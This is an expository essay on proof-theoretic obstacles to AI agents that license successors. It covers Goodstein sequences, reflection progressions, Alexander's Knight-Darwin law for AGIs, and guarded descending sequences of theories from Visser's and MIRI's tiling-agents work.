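The Goodstein sequences, which Reuben Goodstein described in 1944, show that an agent can lose something mathematicians care about in even one hand-over. A sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, so that no number larger than 2 appears. For example, 4 is 2². The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, which turns 2² into 3³ − 1, or 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2. Replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next step replaces 4 with 5, and so on.

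The sequence that starts with 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that starts with 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an extremely long time, but it reaches zero after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches zero.

The proof assigns an ordinal to each number in the sequence by replacing the current base with ω. The number 4, or 2², becomes ω^ω. The next number, 26, becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base from 3 to 4 doesn't change the ordinal, since ω replaces the base either way, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. So the ordinals keep falling while the numbers grow. Ordinals can't fall forever, so the sequence must reach zero.

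All these ordinals are below ε₀. PA can carry out induction along an ordering of any given length below ε₀, so for each particular starting number it proves that the sequence reaches zero. But no single length below ε₀ is enough for all starting numbers. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA can't prove that the sequence reaches zero for every starting number.

U_1 can prove it in three steps.

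1. For every x, PA proves that the sequence starting from x reaches zero. PA can establish this fact about its own proofs, because there is a uniform recipe for writing them down.
2. For every x, if PA proves that the sequence starting from x reaches zero, then it does. This is an instance of the soundness schema for PA.
3. So for every x, the sequence starting from x reaches zero.

The second step depends on the variable x in the schema. Turing's axioms would give the step for any particular number, such as 4 or 5, but PA can already prove those cases without them. They would not give the general statement. Even adding every true Π1 statement to PA isn't enough to prove that all Goodstein sequences reach zero.

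For example, a machine might lock a door, run through the Goodstein sequence for whatever number a user enters, and unlock the door when the sequence reaches zero. The goal is that the door never stays locked forever. An agent that uses U_1 can prove that the machine meets this goal for every number, and can build it. Its successor, which uses U_0, is still reliable in that it will prove nothing false, but it can't approve the same design. If someone tells the successor which number the user will enter, it can find a proof for that number and approve a machine that accepts only that number.

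The parent could keep this particular theorem available to the successor by adding it as an axiom. Let θ be the statement that all Goodstein sequences reach zero. If PA + θ proves φ, then PA proves "if θ, then φ". The parent can infer "if θ, then φ" from the soundness schema for PA. It has already proved θ, so it can infer φ. An agent that uses U_1 can therefore fully license a successor that uses PA + θ, and the same holds for any other theorem the parent has proved.

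But this doesn't make the line of successors any longer. A successor that uses PA plus a single extra axiom can't fully license even PA, so it can't hand over to an agent that uses plain PA. The parent can pass on any finite number of theorems it thinks of in advance, but it can't pass on the schema it got them from. Its successors would need that schema to license anyone else to use PA, and to prove theorems the parent didn't foresee.

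### Climbing instead of licensing

Moving up from one theory to the next assumes that accepting a theory somehow compels us to accept that it is consistent. *Truth and Turing* describes this assumption and asks who would work in PA while believing it inconsistent. Aaronson similarly argues that someone who believes PA is sound must also believe that PA is consistent, that PA plus this statement is consistent, and so on. If people can get from U_0 to U_1 so easily, perhaps an agent could too, and then make up for what each hand-over loses.

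Philosophers call the idea that accepting a theory brings such further obligations "implicit commitment". *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* formalises this idea as an operation that takes each theory to the statements its supporters are committed to. The operation obeys two principles. Roughly, invariance makes the commitments independent of how the axioms are presented, and reflection requires anyone who recognises that a theory includes φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on to accept that φ holds for every number. Together they imply that anyone who accepts a theory is committed to at least its whole soundness schema. Either principle alone is compatible with having no commitments beyond the theory, so someone who wants to stop at PA can consistently do so by giving up one of them.

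There could be good reasons for stopping. A person might accept PA because each axiom seems evident, without having any view about its theorems as a whole. Or they might use PA only as a working hypothesis. Aaronson's argument applies to people who already believe that PA is sound, and he says that the later consistency statements shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts it.

An agent that acts only on proofs is in a similar position. It accepts PA only in the sense that it will act on a proof in PA, and it holds no separate belief that PA is sound. The soundness schema for PA isn't a theorem of PA, so the agent's rule doesn't allow it to act on the schema, and moving to U_1 would be a new commitment.

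Climbing one step can take an agent from a consistent theory to an inconsistent one. Suppose an agent uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". In the register task it would never write a wrong pair, because its theory is consistent and so can't prove that 3 times 5 is 12. If the agent then climbs one step by adding the soundness schema for its theory, the enlarged theory proves that the old one is consistent, and hence that PA is consistent. But it keeps the axiom that PA is inconsistent, so it can prove anything, and the agent may write 3 and 5 and lose 1,000 dollars. Climbing is safe if the agent starts from a sound theory, but the agent has no way to prove that it does.

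The designers, who do believe that PA is sound, could program the agent to climb, for instance by adopting the soundness schema for its current theory once a day. If it runs forever, it will eventually accept every theorem of U_ω and nothing else, so U_ω is its real theory for the purpose of licensing. To build a successor with the same program, it would have to prove that everything provable in U_ω is true, and neither U_ω nor any of the theories it uses along the way can prove that. The Löbian obstacle therefore applies to climbing agents just as it does to agents whose theory is fixed.

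A more ambitious rule would let an agent jump through infinite stages. Georg Kreisel's *autonomous* progressions allow a jump to stage α only after an earlier stage has established that the ordering up to α is a well-ordering, or has proved a suitable form of induction along it. *Hierarchies of Tarskian truth predicates* (2022) explains the motive for a related hierarchy of theories. We convince ourselves that a theory is sound by induction along the stages below it, so we have to be able to prove that its index is an ordinal, even if it is one in fact. Higher stages prove this for larger ordinals, which permits further jumps.

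This keeps out the artificial notations in the completeness theorems, since nobody can use one before proving that it is genuine. In the 1960s Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently used autonomous progressions to find how far predicative mathematics can go, meaning mathematics that never defines a set in terms of a totality that contains the set. They found that it stops at the ordinal now called Γ₀. An agent that followed an autonomous rule would also have a limit. Its rule is a program, so another program could list everything the agent will ever accept, and that list is again a single theory that can't prove its own soundness schema.

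### Alexander's law for parents and children

Samuel Alexander's *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) reaches a similar limit without choosing a progression. It considers idealised artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that know only true things and everything that follows from what they know. The Knight-Darwin law, named after Andrew Knight and Charles Darwin, is a biological principle that no line of organisms can reproduce forever without an occasional second parent. Alexander argues that the same is true of AGIs whose creators know them to be truthful.

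The argument measures an AGI by the ordinals it can name. A program counts as a notation if everything it prints is a notation, and it names the smallest ordinal greater than all those named by its outputs. A program that stops without printing anything therefore names 0, one that prints only that program names 1, and one that prints notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names ω. An AGI's level is the smallest ordinal greater than all those named by programs it knows to be notations.

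Suppose that X creates Y and knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful.

1. From Y's code, X can write a program P that prints every notation Y would list if someone told it to spend eternity listing notations. X never has to run P.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints is a notation. It therefore knows that P is a notation.
3. P names the smallest ordinal greater than all those that Y can name, which is exactly Y's level.
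4. X knows a notation for Y's level, so its own level is higher.

Since ordinals can't decrease forever, there can't be an endless line of truthful AGIs in which each one knows the code and the truthfulness of the next. An AGI can print a copy of itself, but it can't know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it was truthful itself. Picking the child's design at random from a list doesn't help, since the parent would have to know that every design on the list was truthful. The child may well be faster than its parent and better at practical tasks. Alexander compares this with the hydra game of Kirby and Paris, in which a hydra seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies if the player keeps cutting.

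In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Alexander had already concluded that the result suggests scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs design ever more intelligent successors. It doesn't rule one out. How much scepticism it justifies depends on whether naming large ordinals is a good measure of intelligence. Alexander defends it as one aspect of intelligence, arguing that naming larger ordinals takes creativity and pattern-matching, but accepts that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. The theorem doesn't show that a child must be worse than its parent at anything else. It also assumes the parent knows that everything the child knows is true, whereas a parent with a narrow goal could settle for knowing much less.

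Alexander's law doesn't rule out a child with two parents. Two AGIs could each write part of the child's code and keep it secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the argument wouldn't apply, yet both could trust the child if they trusted each other. This is less promising for agents that act only on proofs. If each needed a full licence for the other's theory, the licences would form a circle, which is impossible, so the agents would have to trust each other on some other ground. If a single AGI had created both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child's level would still be below that AGI's.

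The law also needs agents that can reason about notations, and arithmetic cannot express the property of being a notation. Expressing it requires statements about all sets of numbers, and Pakhomov and Walsh ruled out endless lines of licences for statements of that kind. Alexander acknowledges in a footnote that logicians have constructed infinite descending chains of theories, but replies that these constructions work only for weaker languages. The language of arithmetic is one of them, and an agent needs nothing stronger if its goals concern only numbers.

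## Defining a sequence with no last theory and keeping it consistent

A line of agents that moves down an ascending progression of theories eventually ends because the progression has a lowest theory. The negative whole numbers have no lowest member, since −1 is followed by −2, −3, and so on. If theories could be arranged like that, with each one proving the soundness schema of the next, a line of successors could go on forever.

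The simplest way to get such theories is to define them by the property they should have. For every n, let W_n be PA plus the soundness schema for W_(n+1). MIRI's researchers called such a sequence a "waterfall". The axioms of an agent that uses W_0 would fully justify trusting a successor that uses W_1, and that successor's axioms would do the same for one that uses W_2. The definition picks out definite theories, even though it looks circular, but they are all inconsistent.

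### Why the circular definition works

The ascending progression starts from a known theory, U_0, and builds on it. The new definition has no such starting point, because the axioms of W_0 depend on W_1, which depends on W_2, and so on. Conditions like this can easily fail to determine anything. For example, the fact that everyone in an endless queue is one centimetre taller than the person behind doesn't determine anyone's height.

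A program that meets the condition isn't hard to write. Given a number n, the program lists the axioms of PA, interleaved with one sentence for each formula φ: "for every x, if φ(x) is provable from the axioms that this program lists on input n+1, then φ(x)". The program refers to its own code by quining, like the agents in the 2013 model. It avoids an infinite regress because it writes sentences about what a run on n+1 would list without actually running itself on n+1. Inside arithmetic, the diagonal lemma provides the same self-reference.

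But a different program could also meet the condition, and then it would be unclear which theory "W_0" meant. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* gives a proof, found by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein at MIRI's December 2013 workshop, that this ambiguity can't arise. Suppose that two families of theories, W and V, both satisfy the definition, and that PA proves they do. Call the families equivalent if W_n and V_n have the same theorems for every n. The following argument works in PA.

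1. Assume that PA proves the two families equivalent.
2. Every W_n includes PA, so every W_n also proves them equivalent.
3. W_n can therefore replace "provable in W_(n+1)" with "provable in V_(n+1)" in its own axioms. This turns them into the axioms of V_n, so W_n proves everything that V_n proves.
4. The same argument with W and V exchanged shows that V_n proves everything that W_n proves. So the families are equivalent.

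PA has now proved "if PA proves the families equivalent, then they are equivalent". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they are equivalent.

So Löb's theorem, which prevents an agent from trusting a copy of itself, also guarantees that this definition has only one solution. If each theory referred only to earlier theories in some well-ordering, ordinary induction would be enough to prove this. Stiennon points out that the argument from Löb's theorem needs no such ordering. The argument also covers any other rule that computes a theory's extra axioms from its number.

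Conversely, uniqueness implies Löb's theorem. Suppose S proves "if φ is provable in S, then φ". Consider the equation "T is S plus the axiom that if φ is provable in T, then φ". S is a solution, because it already proves the extra axiom. S + φ is also a solution, because φ is provable in S + φ, so the extra axiom yields φ. There is only one solution, so S and S + φ have the same theorems, and S proves φ.

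Stiennon remarks that the uniqueness theorem might already be in the literature. The literature certainly contained a close relative, Ulf Schmerl's technique of reflexive induction, which Pakhomov and Walsh describe. To prove in a theory that every stage of an ordering has some property, it is enough to prove that a stage has the property whenever the theory can prove that all earlier stages do. This too follows from Löb's theorem.

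### How the unguarded sequence collapses

A proof in W_0 uses some axioms of PA and some statements about the soundness of W_1. Raising every index in the proof by one seems to turn it into a proof in W_1 that uses statements about the soundness of W_2. W_1 would then prove the same things as W_0, apart from the numbering.

Editing the numbers in a written proof isn't quite rigorous, because the indices are ordinary numbers that can be used in calculations inside arithmetical formulas. But uniqueness gives the same result, because the sequence W_1, W_2, W_3, ..., renumbered from 0, satisfies the same definition as W_0, W_1, W_2, and so on. The collapse can then be proved in four lines.

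1. W_0 proves that W_1 is consistent, by the instance of the soundness schema for 0 = 1.
2. PA proves that W_0 and W_1 have the same theorems, because the renumbered sequence satisfies the same definition.
3. So W_0 proves that W_0 is consistent.
4. So W_0 is inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem.

The same argument applies to every W_n, so none of these theories is any use to an agent.

Stiennon has a shorter proof. Suppose that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves 0 = 1, so PA plus the soundness schema for that theory also proves 0 = 1. This makes the previous theory in the sequence inconsistent. So a sequence of inconsistent theories satisfies the definition, and no other sequence does.

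It may seem odd that the theories fail when none of them has an axiom about its own soundness. Yablo's paradox is similar. It consists of an endless list of sentences, each of which states that all the later ones are false. No sentence refers to itself, yet no assignment of true and false to the sentences works. (If one of them is true, then all the later ones are false. But then the next sentence is false while everything after it is also false, which is exactly what would make it true. If none of them is true, every one of them is true.)

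### No sequence can descend provably at every step

The index shift works because every W_n follows the same rule. A designer could instead use a different rule at each step, or require only that each theory prove the next one consistent. Haim Gaifman asked whether a computable sequence of consistent theories could meet even this weaker requirement. Łełyk and Walsh recount the answer, which Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay found independently. Such sequences exist, and their theories can even be sound, but PA does not prove, for any such sequence, the single statement that every theory in it proves the next one consistent.

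Pakhomov and Walsh give a short proof of the negative half, using a base theory weaker than PA. With PA as the base theory, it goes like this. Let DS be the statement that some program lists theories T_0, T_1, T_2, ..., all including PA, such that

- T_0 is consistent,
- each theory proves that the next is consistent, and
- PA proves that each theory does so.

Now reason in PA plus DS.

1. Delete T_0 from the sequence, which leaves T_1, T_2, T_3, and so on.
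2. T_0 can prove that the shortened sequence also meets the three conditions. It proves that T_1 is consistent. It proves that each later theory proves the next consistent, because PA proves this and T_0 includes PA. And since PA's proof is something a computer can check, T_0 also proves that PA has one.
3. So T_0 proves DS. Since T_0 is consistent and includes PA, PA plus DS is consistent.

PA plus DS proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes DS, and no such sequence exists.

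Deleting the first theory plays the same role here as raising the indices did before, but it doesn't require the theories to resemble each other. The unguarded sequence is one case of the theorem. PA proves from the definition that every W_n proves W_(n+1) consistent, and that alone makes the sequence inconsistent.

A designer can still use a gap the theorem leaves open. PA may be able to prove, for each number n separately, that theory n licenses theory n+1, as long as it can't prove the general statement that this holds for every n. Goodstein sequences show the same gap, since PA can prove that any particular sequence reaches zero but can't prove that they all do.

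A designer will probably have to construct a suitable sequence of theories for the purpose. Walsh explains that the theories mathematicians use in practice, from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, seem to be well-ordered by consistency strength (counting theories of equal strength as one), which would rule out an endless descending sequence among them. All the known exceptions come from self-reference and other ad hoc tricks. Nobody knows how to prove that natural theories are always well-ordered, because "natural" has no precise definition.

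### Adding a guard

The repair is to put a condition in front of each theory's extra axioms. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF set theory. D_n is PA plus "if ψ(n), then the soundness schema of D_(n+1)". Written out, D_n has one extra axiom for each formula φ:

if ψ(n), then for every x, if φ(x) is provable in D_(n+1), then φ(x).

The condition ψ(n) is called the guard. This definition is as circular as the previous one, but a program can compute the extra axioms of D_n from n, so the uniqueness theorem applies to it too.

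Suppose an agent uses D_7 and wants a successor that uses D_8. A computer can check that 7 does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF. PA can reproduce this check, so PA proves ψ(7). D_7 includes PA, so it also proves ψ(7) and can then prove the whole soundness schema for D_8 unconditionally, which fully licenses the successor. The successor can make the same check for 8 and license an agent that uses D_9. As long as ZF is consistent, every number passes the check. All the agents can use the same program to list their axioms, with only the number n changing from parent to successor.

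The index shift no longer works, because renumbering D_1, D_2, D_3, ... from 0 gives theory number n the guard ψ(n+1) instead of ψ(n), so the renumbered sequence satisfies a different definition. To show that D_0 and D_1 have the same theorems despite this, PA could first check that ψ(0) and ψ(1) are both true. But it would then have to show that the soundness schemas for D_1 and D_2 are interchangeable, which raises the same question about D_1 and D_2, then D_2 and D_3, and so on. PA can check any finite number of guards, but the argument needs all of them. "ψ(n) for every n" means that ZF is consistent, which PA can't prove if ZF is in fact consistent.

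Since D_n proves its own guard, it has exactly the same theorems as PA plus the soundness schema for D_(n+1). So the guarded theories satisfy the original, unguarded definition. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, which applies only to families that PA can prove to satisfy the definition. PA can prove this of individual theories such as D_7 or D_8, but not of all the D_n at once. The guard changes only what PA can prove about the sequence in general, not what D_n can prove once it has checked n.

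The choice of guard depends on how strong the base theory is. If the designers added the axiom "ZF is consistent" to the base theory, it would prove every guard at once, and the sequence would collapse like the unguarded one. They would then need a guard that the stronger base theory couldn't prove.

No theory in the sequence, not just the base theory, can be allowed to prove the guard for all n, which is why the guard is about something as strong as ZF. Suppose the designers use PA in place of ZF, so that the guard is "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA". PA can check this for each particular n but can't prove it for all n at once. However, D_0 proves that D_1 is consistent, and D_1 includes PA, so D_0 proves that PA is consistent and therefore that the guard holds for all n. Every other theory in the sequence proves this too, for the same reason. The argument of Friedman,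 Smoryński and Solovay then applies with PA plus "PA is consistent" as the base theory, because every D_n includes this stronger theory, and the stronger theory proves that every D_n proves the next one consistent. The whole sequence is therefore inconsistent.

### A guard that fails at three

A much simpler guard shows how the theories fit together. Let ψ(n) mean "n is less than 3". It's easiest to start with D_3.

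- D_3 has the guard "3 is less than 3", which is false. PA already proves any conditional whose first half it can refute, so the extra axioms add nothing. D_3 is PA, or U_0.
- D_2 has the guard "2 is less than 3", which is true. So D_2 is PA plus the soundness schema for D_3, which makes it U_1.
- D_1 is PA plus the soundness schema for D_2, which makes it U_2.
- D_0 is PA plus the soundness schema for D_1, which makes it U_3.

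The first four theories are therefore U_3, U_2, U_1 and U_0, which is PA, and every theory from D_4 on is also PA. An agent that starts with D_0 can hand over three times. The agent with D_3 can't license a successor that uses D_4, because both theories are PA. The index shift fails here because D_0 is U_3 and D_1 is U_2, which are different theories.

If ZF were inconsistent, the original guard would work in much the same way. There would be a smallest number N that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. The guards would be true for every number below N and false at N itself. D_N would be PA, D_(N−1) would be U_1, and D_0 would be U_N. The sequence down to D_N would be an ordinary ascending progression in reverse order. (Some later guards would be true again, but this makes no difference to D_0, because D_N has no use for the theories after it.)

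PA can't prove that D_0 isn't just a very high finite stage of the progression, with a limit on the number of hand-overs. An agent that starts at U_ω has to choose such a limit for all its descendants. With the guarded sequence, no agent has to choose one, because the first contradiction in ZF would set the limit, and if ZF is consistent there is no limit.

### Why the guarded theories are consistent

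Blocking the argument that derived a contradiction from the unguarded sequence doesn't rule out other contradictions. The proof that there are none starts from the finite case, and its first part takes place inside ZF.

1. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let N be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in it.
2. Then D_0 has the same theorems as U_N, as just described.
3. Every finite stage of the ascending progression is consistent. ZF can prove this because it can define the set of natural numbers and show, by induction on k, that everything U_k proves is true of them.
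4. So D_0 is consistent.

This shows that ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then D_0 is consistent". By contraposition, ZF also proves "if D_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". The rest of the argument takes place outside ZF.

5. Suppose that D_0 is inconsistent. A finite computation would show this, so ZF would prove it.
6. ZF would then prove its own consistency, by the statement just established. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would be inconsistent.

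So if ZF is consistent, D_0 is too, and it follows that D_1 is consistent. If D_1 were inconsistent, a finite computation would show it, and D_0 would prove it. But D_0 also proves that D_1 is consistent, so D_0 would itself be inconsistent. The same argument shows that D_2 is consistent, and so on through the sequence.

The proof is indirect. The theories need close analysis only in the case where ZF is inconsistent, which hardly anyone believes. In that case the sequence is a finite tower and cannot lead to a contradiction. Gödel's theorem then extends the conclusion to the case people care about, in which the sequence is endless.

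Steps 5 and 6 also work inside ZF, so ZF proves that if D_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent. As shown earlier, ZF also proves that if D_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. ZF therefore proves that D_0 is consistent, without the added assumption that ZF is consistent.

A different guard avoids set theory. Fallenstein suggests it for a related sequence in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent, but it also works here. Let ψ(n) state that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in D_0. The diagonal lemma allows this, even though D_0 is one of the theories being defined. Suppose D_0 were inconsistent, and let N be the smallest number coding a proof of a contradiction in it. The guards would hold below N and fail at N, so D_0 would be U_N. But if PA is sound, so is U_N, and a sound theory has no contradictions, so D_0 must be consistent.

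This proof is more direct and needs a weaker assumption, that every finite stage of the ascending progression is consistent. Anyone who thinks PA is sound should accept this, so designers who trust PA don't also have to trust set theory to believe that their agents' theories are consistent. But both proofs establish only consistency, and the guarded theories are unsound.

### Visser's sequence and Herreshoff's

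Visser studied such a sequence in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (1988), twenty-five years before MIRI published its work on tiling agents. According to Łełyk and Walsh, he constructed a computable sequence of consistent theories, all extending PA, in which each theory proves every instance of the soundness schema for the next. His construction used the recursion theorem from computability theory, which lets a program refer to its own code. Łełyk and Walsh reproduce the result using the diagonal lemma and a base theory weaker than PA. Their guard requires that no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF, instead of checking only n.

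Visser intended the work as a case study of "ungroundedness", not as a study of agents. In the preprint's abstract, Visser compares the two kinds of hierarchy. Ascending hierarchies draw out what is already implicit in mathematical reasoning, through repeated reflection over an idealised stretch of time. Descending hierarchies "rest on presumption". Someone who adopts the first theory claims to know that the second is sound, and the second contains the same kind of claim about the third. Visser calls the theories in such a hierarchy "thoroughly ungrounded".

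With the guard that fails at three, D_0 trusts D_1, which trusts D_2, which trusts D_3, and D_3 is plain PA, which people have reasons to accept. When ZF supplies the guard and is consistent, the chain never reaches a theory like that. Every D_n includes the axioms of PA, but whatever it adds to them is a claim about the next theory. People can still have good reasons to think the sequence is consistent, as the proofs above show, but those reasons come from outside the sequence.

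Marcello Herreshoff's version belongs to the work on tiling agents. According to the announcement of the 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a MIRI workshop in April 2013 refined that work further. Fallenstein describes the result as a sequence of consistent theories extending PA, each of which proves the next one sound. Jacob Hilton proved the sequence consistent with an argument similar to the one above that uses ZF.

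The MIRI group probably didn't know about Visser's preprint when it found the sequence. Fallenstein's December 2013 note credits earlier work by Herreshoff, Hilton and Yudkowsky, but not Visser. Stiennon was also unsure whether the uniqueness theorem was new, which suggests that the group was working things out for itself without a full search of the literature. This is weak evidence, since hurried workshop notes often leave out references. The neglect seems to have been mutual, since Łełyk and Walsh, writing in 2025, call the method "Visser's technique" and cite nothing from MIRI.

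## Checking what the reversed sequence licenses and what it does not

Suppose four agents, numbered 0 to 3, work on the register task in turn. In the original task, the successor could only write a pair of numbers. Now each agent can also build another agent, so its proofs have to cover that action too. Let Safe(a) be the arithmetical statement that if an agent takes action a, the payoff is 20 dollars or nothing. Agent n takes action a only after proving Safe(a) in D_n.

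Agent 0 wants to build agent 1, and argues as follows.

1. The number 0 does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF. A computation confirms this, so D_0 proves the guard ψ(0).
2. Given the guard, the axioms of D_0 yield the soundness schema for D_1. Agent 0 needs just one instance: for every action a, if D_1 proves Safe(a), then Safe(a).
3. Agent 1's program takes an action only after finding a proof in D_1 that the action is safe.
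4. So anything agent 1 does leads to 20 dollars or nothing. If it does nothing, the payoff is 0.
5. Building agent 1 is therefore safe.

The next two hand-overs follow the same pattern.

| Hand-over | Guard the parent checks | Schema the parent uses |
|---|---|---|
| D_0 to D_1 | ψ(0) | soundness of D_1 |
| D_1 to D_2 | ψ(1) | soundness of D_2 |
| D_2 to D_3 | ψ(2) | soundness of D_3 |

Agent 3 finds that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 · 6 = 12, which PA can prove without the extra axioms. It writes 2 and 6 and earns the 20 dollars. It doesn't check a guard, because it has nobody to license.

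Agent 0 can rule out that its successor will write 3 and 5, which a parent that shared its successor's theory couldn't do. D_0 proves that if D_1 proves Right(3, 5), then Right(3, 5) holds. D_0 also proves that 3 times 5 isn't 12, so it proves that D_1 has no proof of Right(3, 5).

Agent 0 never has to check ψ(1) or ψ(2). Building agent 2 is one of agent 1's actions, so agent 1 needs a proof in D_1 that building it is safe, and agent 0 already trusts proofs in D_1. Agent 0's licence for agent 1 therefore also covers what later agents do. If agent 1 found that its guard failed, it couldn't license agent 2, but it could still write a pair itself or leave the registers unchanged.

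With any usual coding, 0, 1 and 2 are too small to code a proof, so these checks are trivial. Later checks aren't much harder. At hand-over number ten billion, an agent has to decode an eleven-digit number and see whether it codes a proof of a contradiction.

### The four aims

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had four aims for a solution to the Löbian obstacle:

- the agents' trust should never fall below the base theory T;
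- there should be no gap between "each case is provable" and "all cases hold";
- an agent should be able to trust its own code;
- it should trust an outside copy of its own prover as much as the prover it runs.

They claim only the first two for the guarded sequence.

The sequence more than achieves the first aim. After checking its guard, an agent using D_n can prove that D_(n+1) is sound. D_(n+1) includes PA, so the agent can also prove that PA is sound. Every D_n therefore includes U_1, and every agent can prove that all Goodstein sequences reach zero, which the agent at U_0 in the ascending progression couldn't do.

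D_(n+1) also includes U_1, and PA can verify this by checking one more guard. So D_n proves the soundness schema for U_1 and therefore includes U_2. Repeating the argument with enough checks shows that D_n includes U_k for any particular k, and hence everything in U_ω. A line that starts at U_ω has to drop to a finite stage at its first hand-over, but a line that uses the guarded theories always stays above U_ω.

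An agent that uses D_n still can't license a successor that uses U_ω. PA can prove that if U_ω is consistent, then D_n is consistent, by considering two cases. If ZF is inconsistent, D_n has the same theorems as some finite stage U_k, which is part of U_ω. If ZF is consistent, D_n is consistent, as shown earlier. So if D_n proved that U_ω is consistent, it would prove its own consistency.

The reversed sequence only partly achieves the second aim. If D_n proves that every case of a statement has a proof in PA or in D_(n+1), it can conclude that every case is true. But it can't always do this for proofs in D_n itself. It can't, for example, when the statement is that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in D_n.

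1. If D_n is consistent, φ(x) is true for every x, and a computation shows this for each x separately. So D_n proves every case.
2. If D_n is inconsistent, it proves everything, including every case of φ(x).
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so D_n proves that every case of φ(x) is provable in D_n.
4. But "φ(x) for every x" means that D_n is consistent, which D_n can't prove.

The same argument works for any consistent theory that includes PA, so no sequence could close this gap completely.

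A worse gap is that each D_n proves the guards ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, one at a time, but also proves that some guard fails, since the index shift would otherwise lead to a contradiction. The mathematics blogger Yan Sheng describes the same pattern in a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency. For each number, the theory proves that this number doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, yet it also proves that some number does. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. So the claim to have achieved the second aim holds for proofs in T, but D_n can prove every case of a statement and still disprove the general statement.

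The third aim matters even to an agent that never builds a successor. If an agent uses D_7 today and will still be running tomorrow, it may need to prove that its actions tomorrow will be safe. This is no easier than licensing a successor that uses D_7. The agent could instead move to D_8 tomorrow, D_9 the day after, and so on. Its program would stay the same apart from a counter, and each day it could license the next day's version. But it could never prove that the theory it was currently using was sound.

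As for the fourth aim, suppose that a machine on the next desk searches for proofs in D_7, as the agent does, and reports a proof that a certain valve never opens. The agent can conclude that a proof exists in D_7, but not that the valve stays shut. If the agent's own prover had found the same proof, the agent would act on it. The agent could ask for the full proof and check it, or search until it found the proof itself. But neither would justify connecting the machine to the valve controls, because that requires proving that whatever the machine reports will be true. The agent could prove this if the machine searched for proofs in D_8 instead. An agent can therefore rely on a weaker prover without checking each proof, but not on an exact copy of its own.

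### Trust in one direction

A higher index means a weaker theory. D_7 proves that D_8 is consistent, which D_8 can't prove about itself. An agent that uses D_7 can license a successor that uses any later theory in the sequence. It can't license one that uses D_7 or a stronger theory, such as D_6 or D_7 plus the soundness schema for D_7.

This restricts how agents can work together. Suppose one agent uses D_3 and another uses D_8. The first can act on anything the second proves, but not the other way round. Seeing the first agent's full proof may not help the second, because the proof may use axioms that D_8 lacks, as D_3's proof that D_8 is consistent does. In a larger group with different indices, each agent can trust only those with higher indices, so the one with the highest can't trust any of the others.

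Backups need a new index too. If agent 1 might want to restore agent 0's program, it can't license that program with D_0, but it can license it with D_2. The restored program has the same search routine but a weaker set of axioms.

Agent 0 also can't prove that every later licence will succeed, although for any particular k it can check ψ(k) and prove that D_k licenses D_(k+1).

1. D_0 can prove that if a guard failed at k, D_k would have the same theorems as PA. PA can't prove that D_(k+1) is consistent unless PA is inconsistent, because D_(k+1) includes PA.
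2. D_0 proves that PA is consistent. So it could conclude that no guard fails, which means that ZF is consistent.
3. ZF proves that D_0 is consistent, and D_0 can verify that proof. This is a Π1 statement, and the Π1 theorems of a consistent ZF are true.
4. So D_0 would prove its own consistency, and would be inconsistent.

This limitation doesn't make any hand-over unsafe, because a later agent that can't get a licence for its successor doesn't build one. But the limitation matters for goals that need an endless line of agents. For example, if a machine needs a new agent to repair it every year forever, agent 0 can't approve a plan that relies on always having another licensed successor.

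### Do the theories all have the same ordinal?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also state, without a full proof, that all the D_n have the same proof-theoretic ordinal. If so, successors don't become weaker by one standard measure, even though each proves less than its parent. But there are several ways to assign ordinals to theories, which Beklemishev and Pakhomov say writers don't always emphasise. Whether the claim is true, and whether it means much, depends on which one we use.

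The usual definition uses the computable orderings that a theory can prove to be well-orderings. It gives an ordinal only if they really are well-orderings, and at least one of those for D_n is not. This ordering lists the natural numbers in reverse, as ..., 3, 2, 1, 0, but leaves out the first number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF and every larger number. A program can check which numbers to leave out, so the ordering is computable. D_n proves that some number codes such a proof, so it proves that the list is finite and therefore well-ordered. But if ZF is consistent, no numbers are left out and the list has no first item, so it is not a well-ordering.

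This ordering is a variation on Kreisel's. Pohlers, in *Infinitary proof theory*, proves that Kreisel's method works for any consistent set of axioms. Kreisel's ordering would contain an endless descent if the axioms were inconsistent, whereas this one contains an endless descent because they are consistent.

Pakhomov and Walsh assign the value ∞, rather than an ordinal, to a theory that makes this kind of mistake. The problem extends beyond D_n. Walsh considers theories that can express statements about sets of numbers. He shows that if every ordering such a theory proves to be a well-ordering really is one, then every statement it proves of the form "for every set of numbers, ..." is true. Statements that mention only numbers are a special case, so if such a theory proves a false statement about numbers, it also proves that some ordering is a well-ordering when it isn't.

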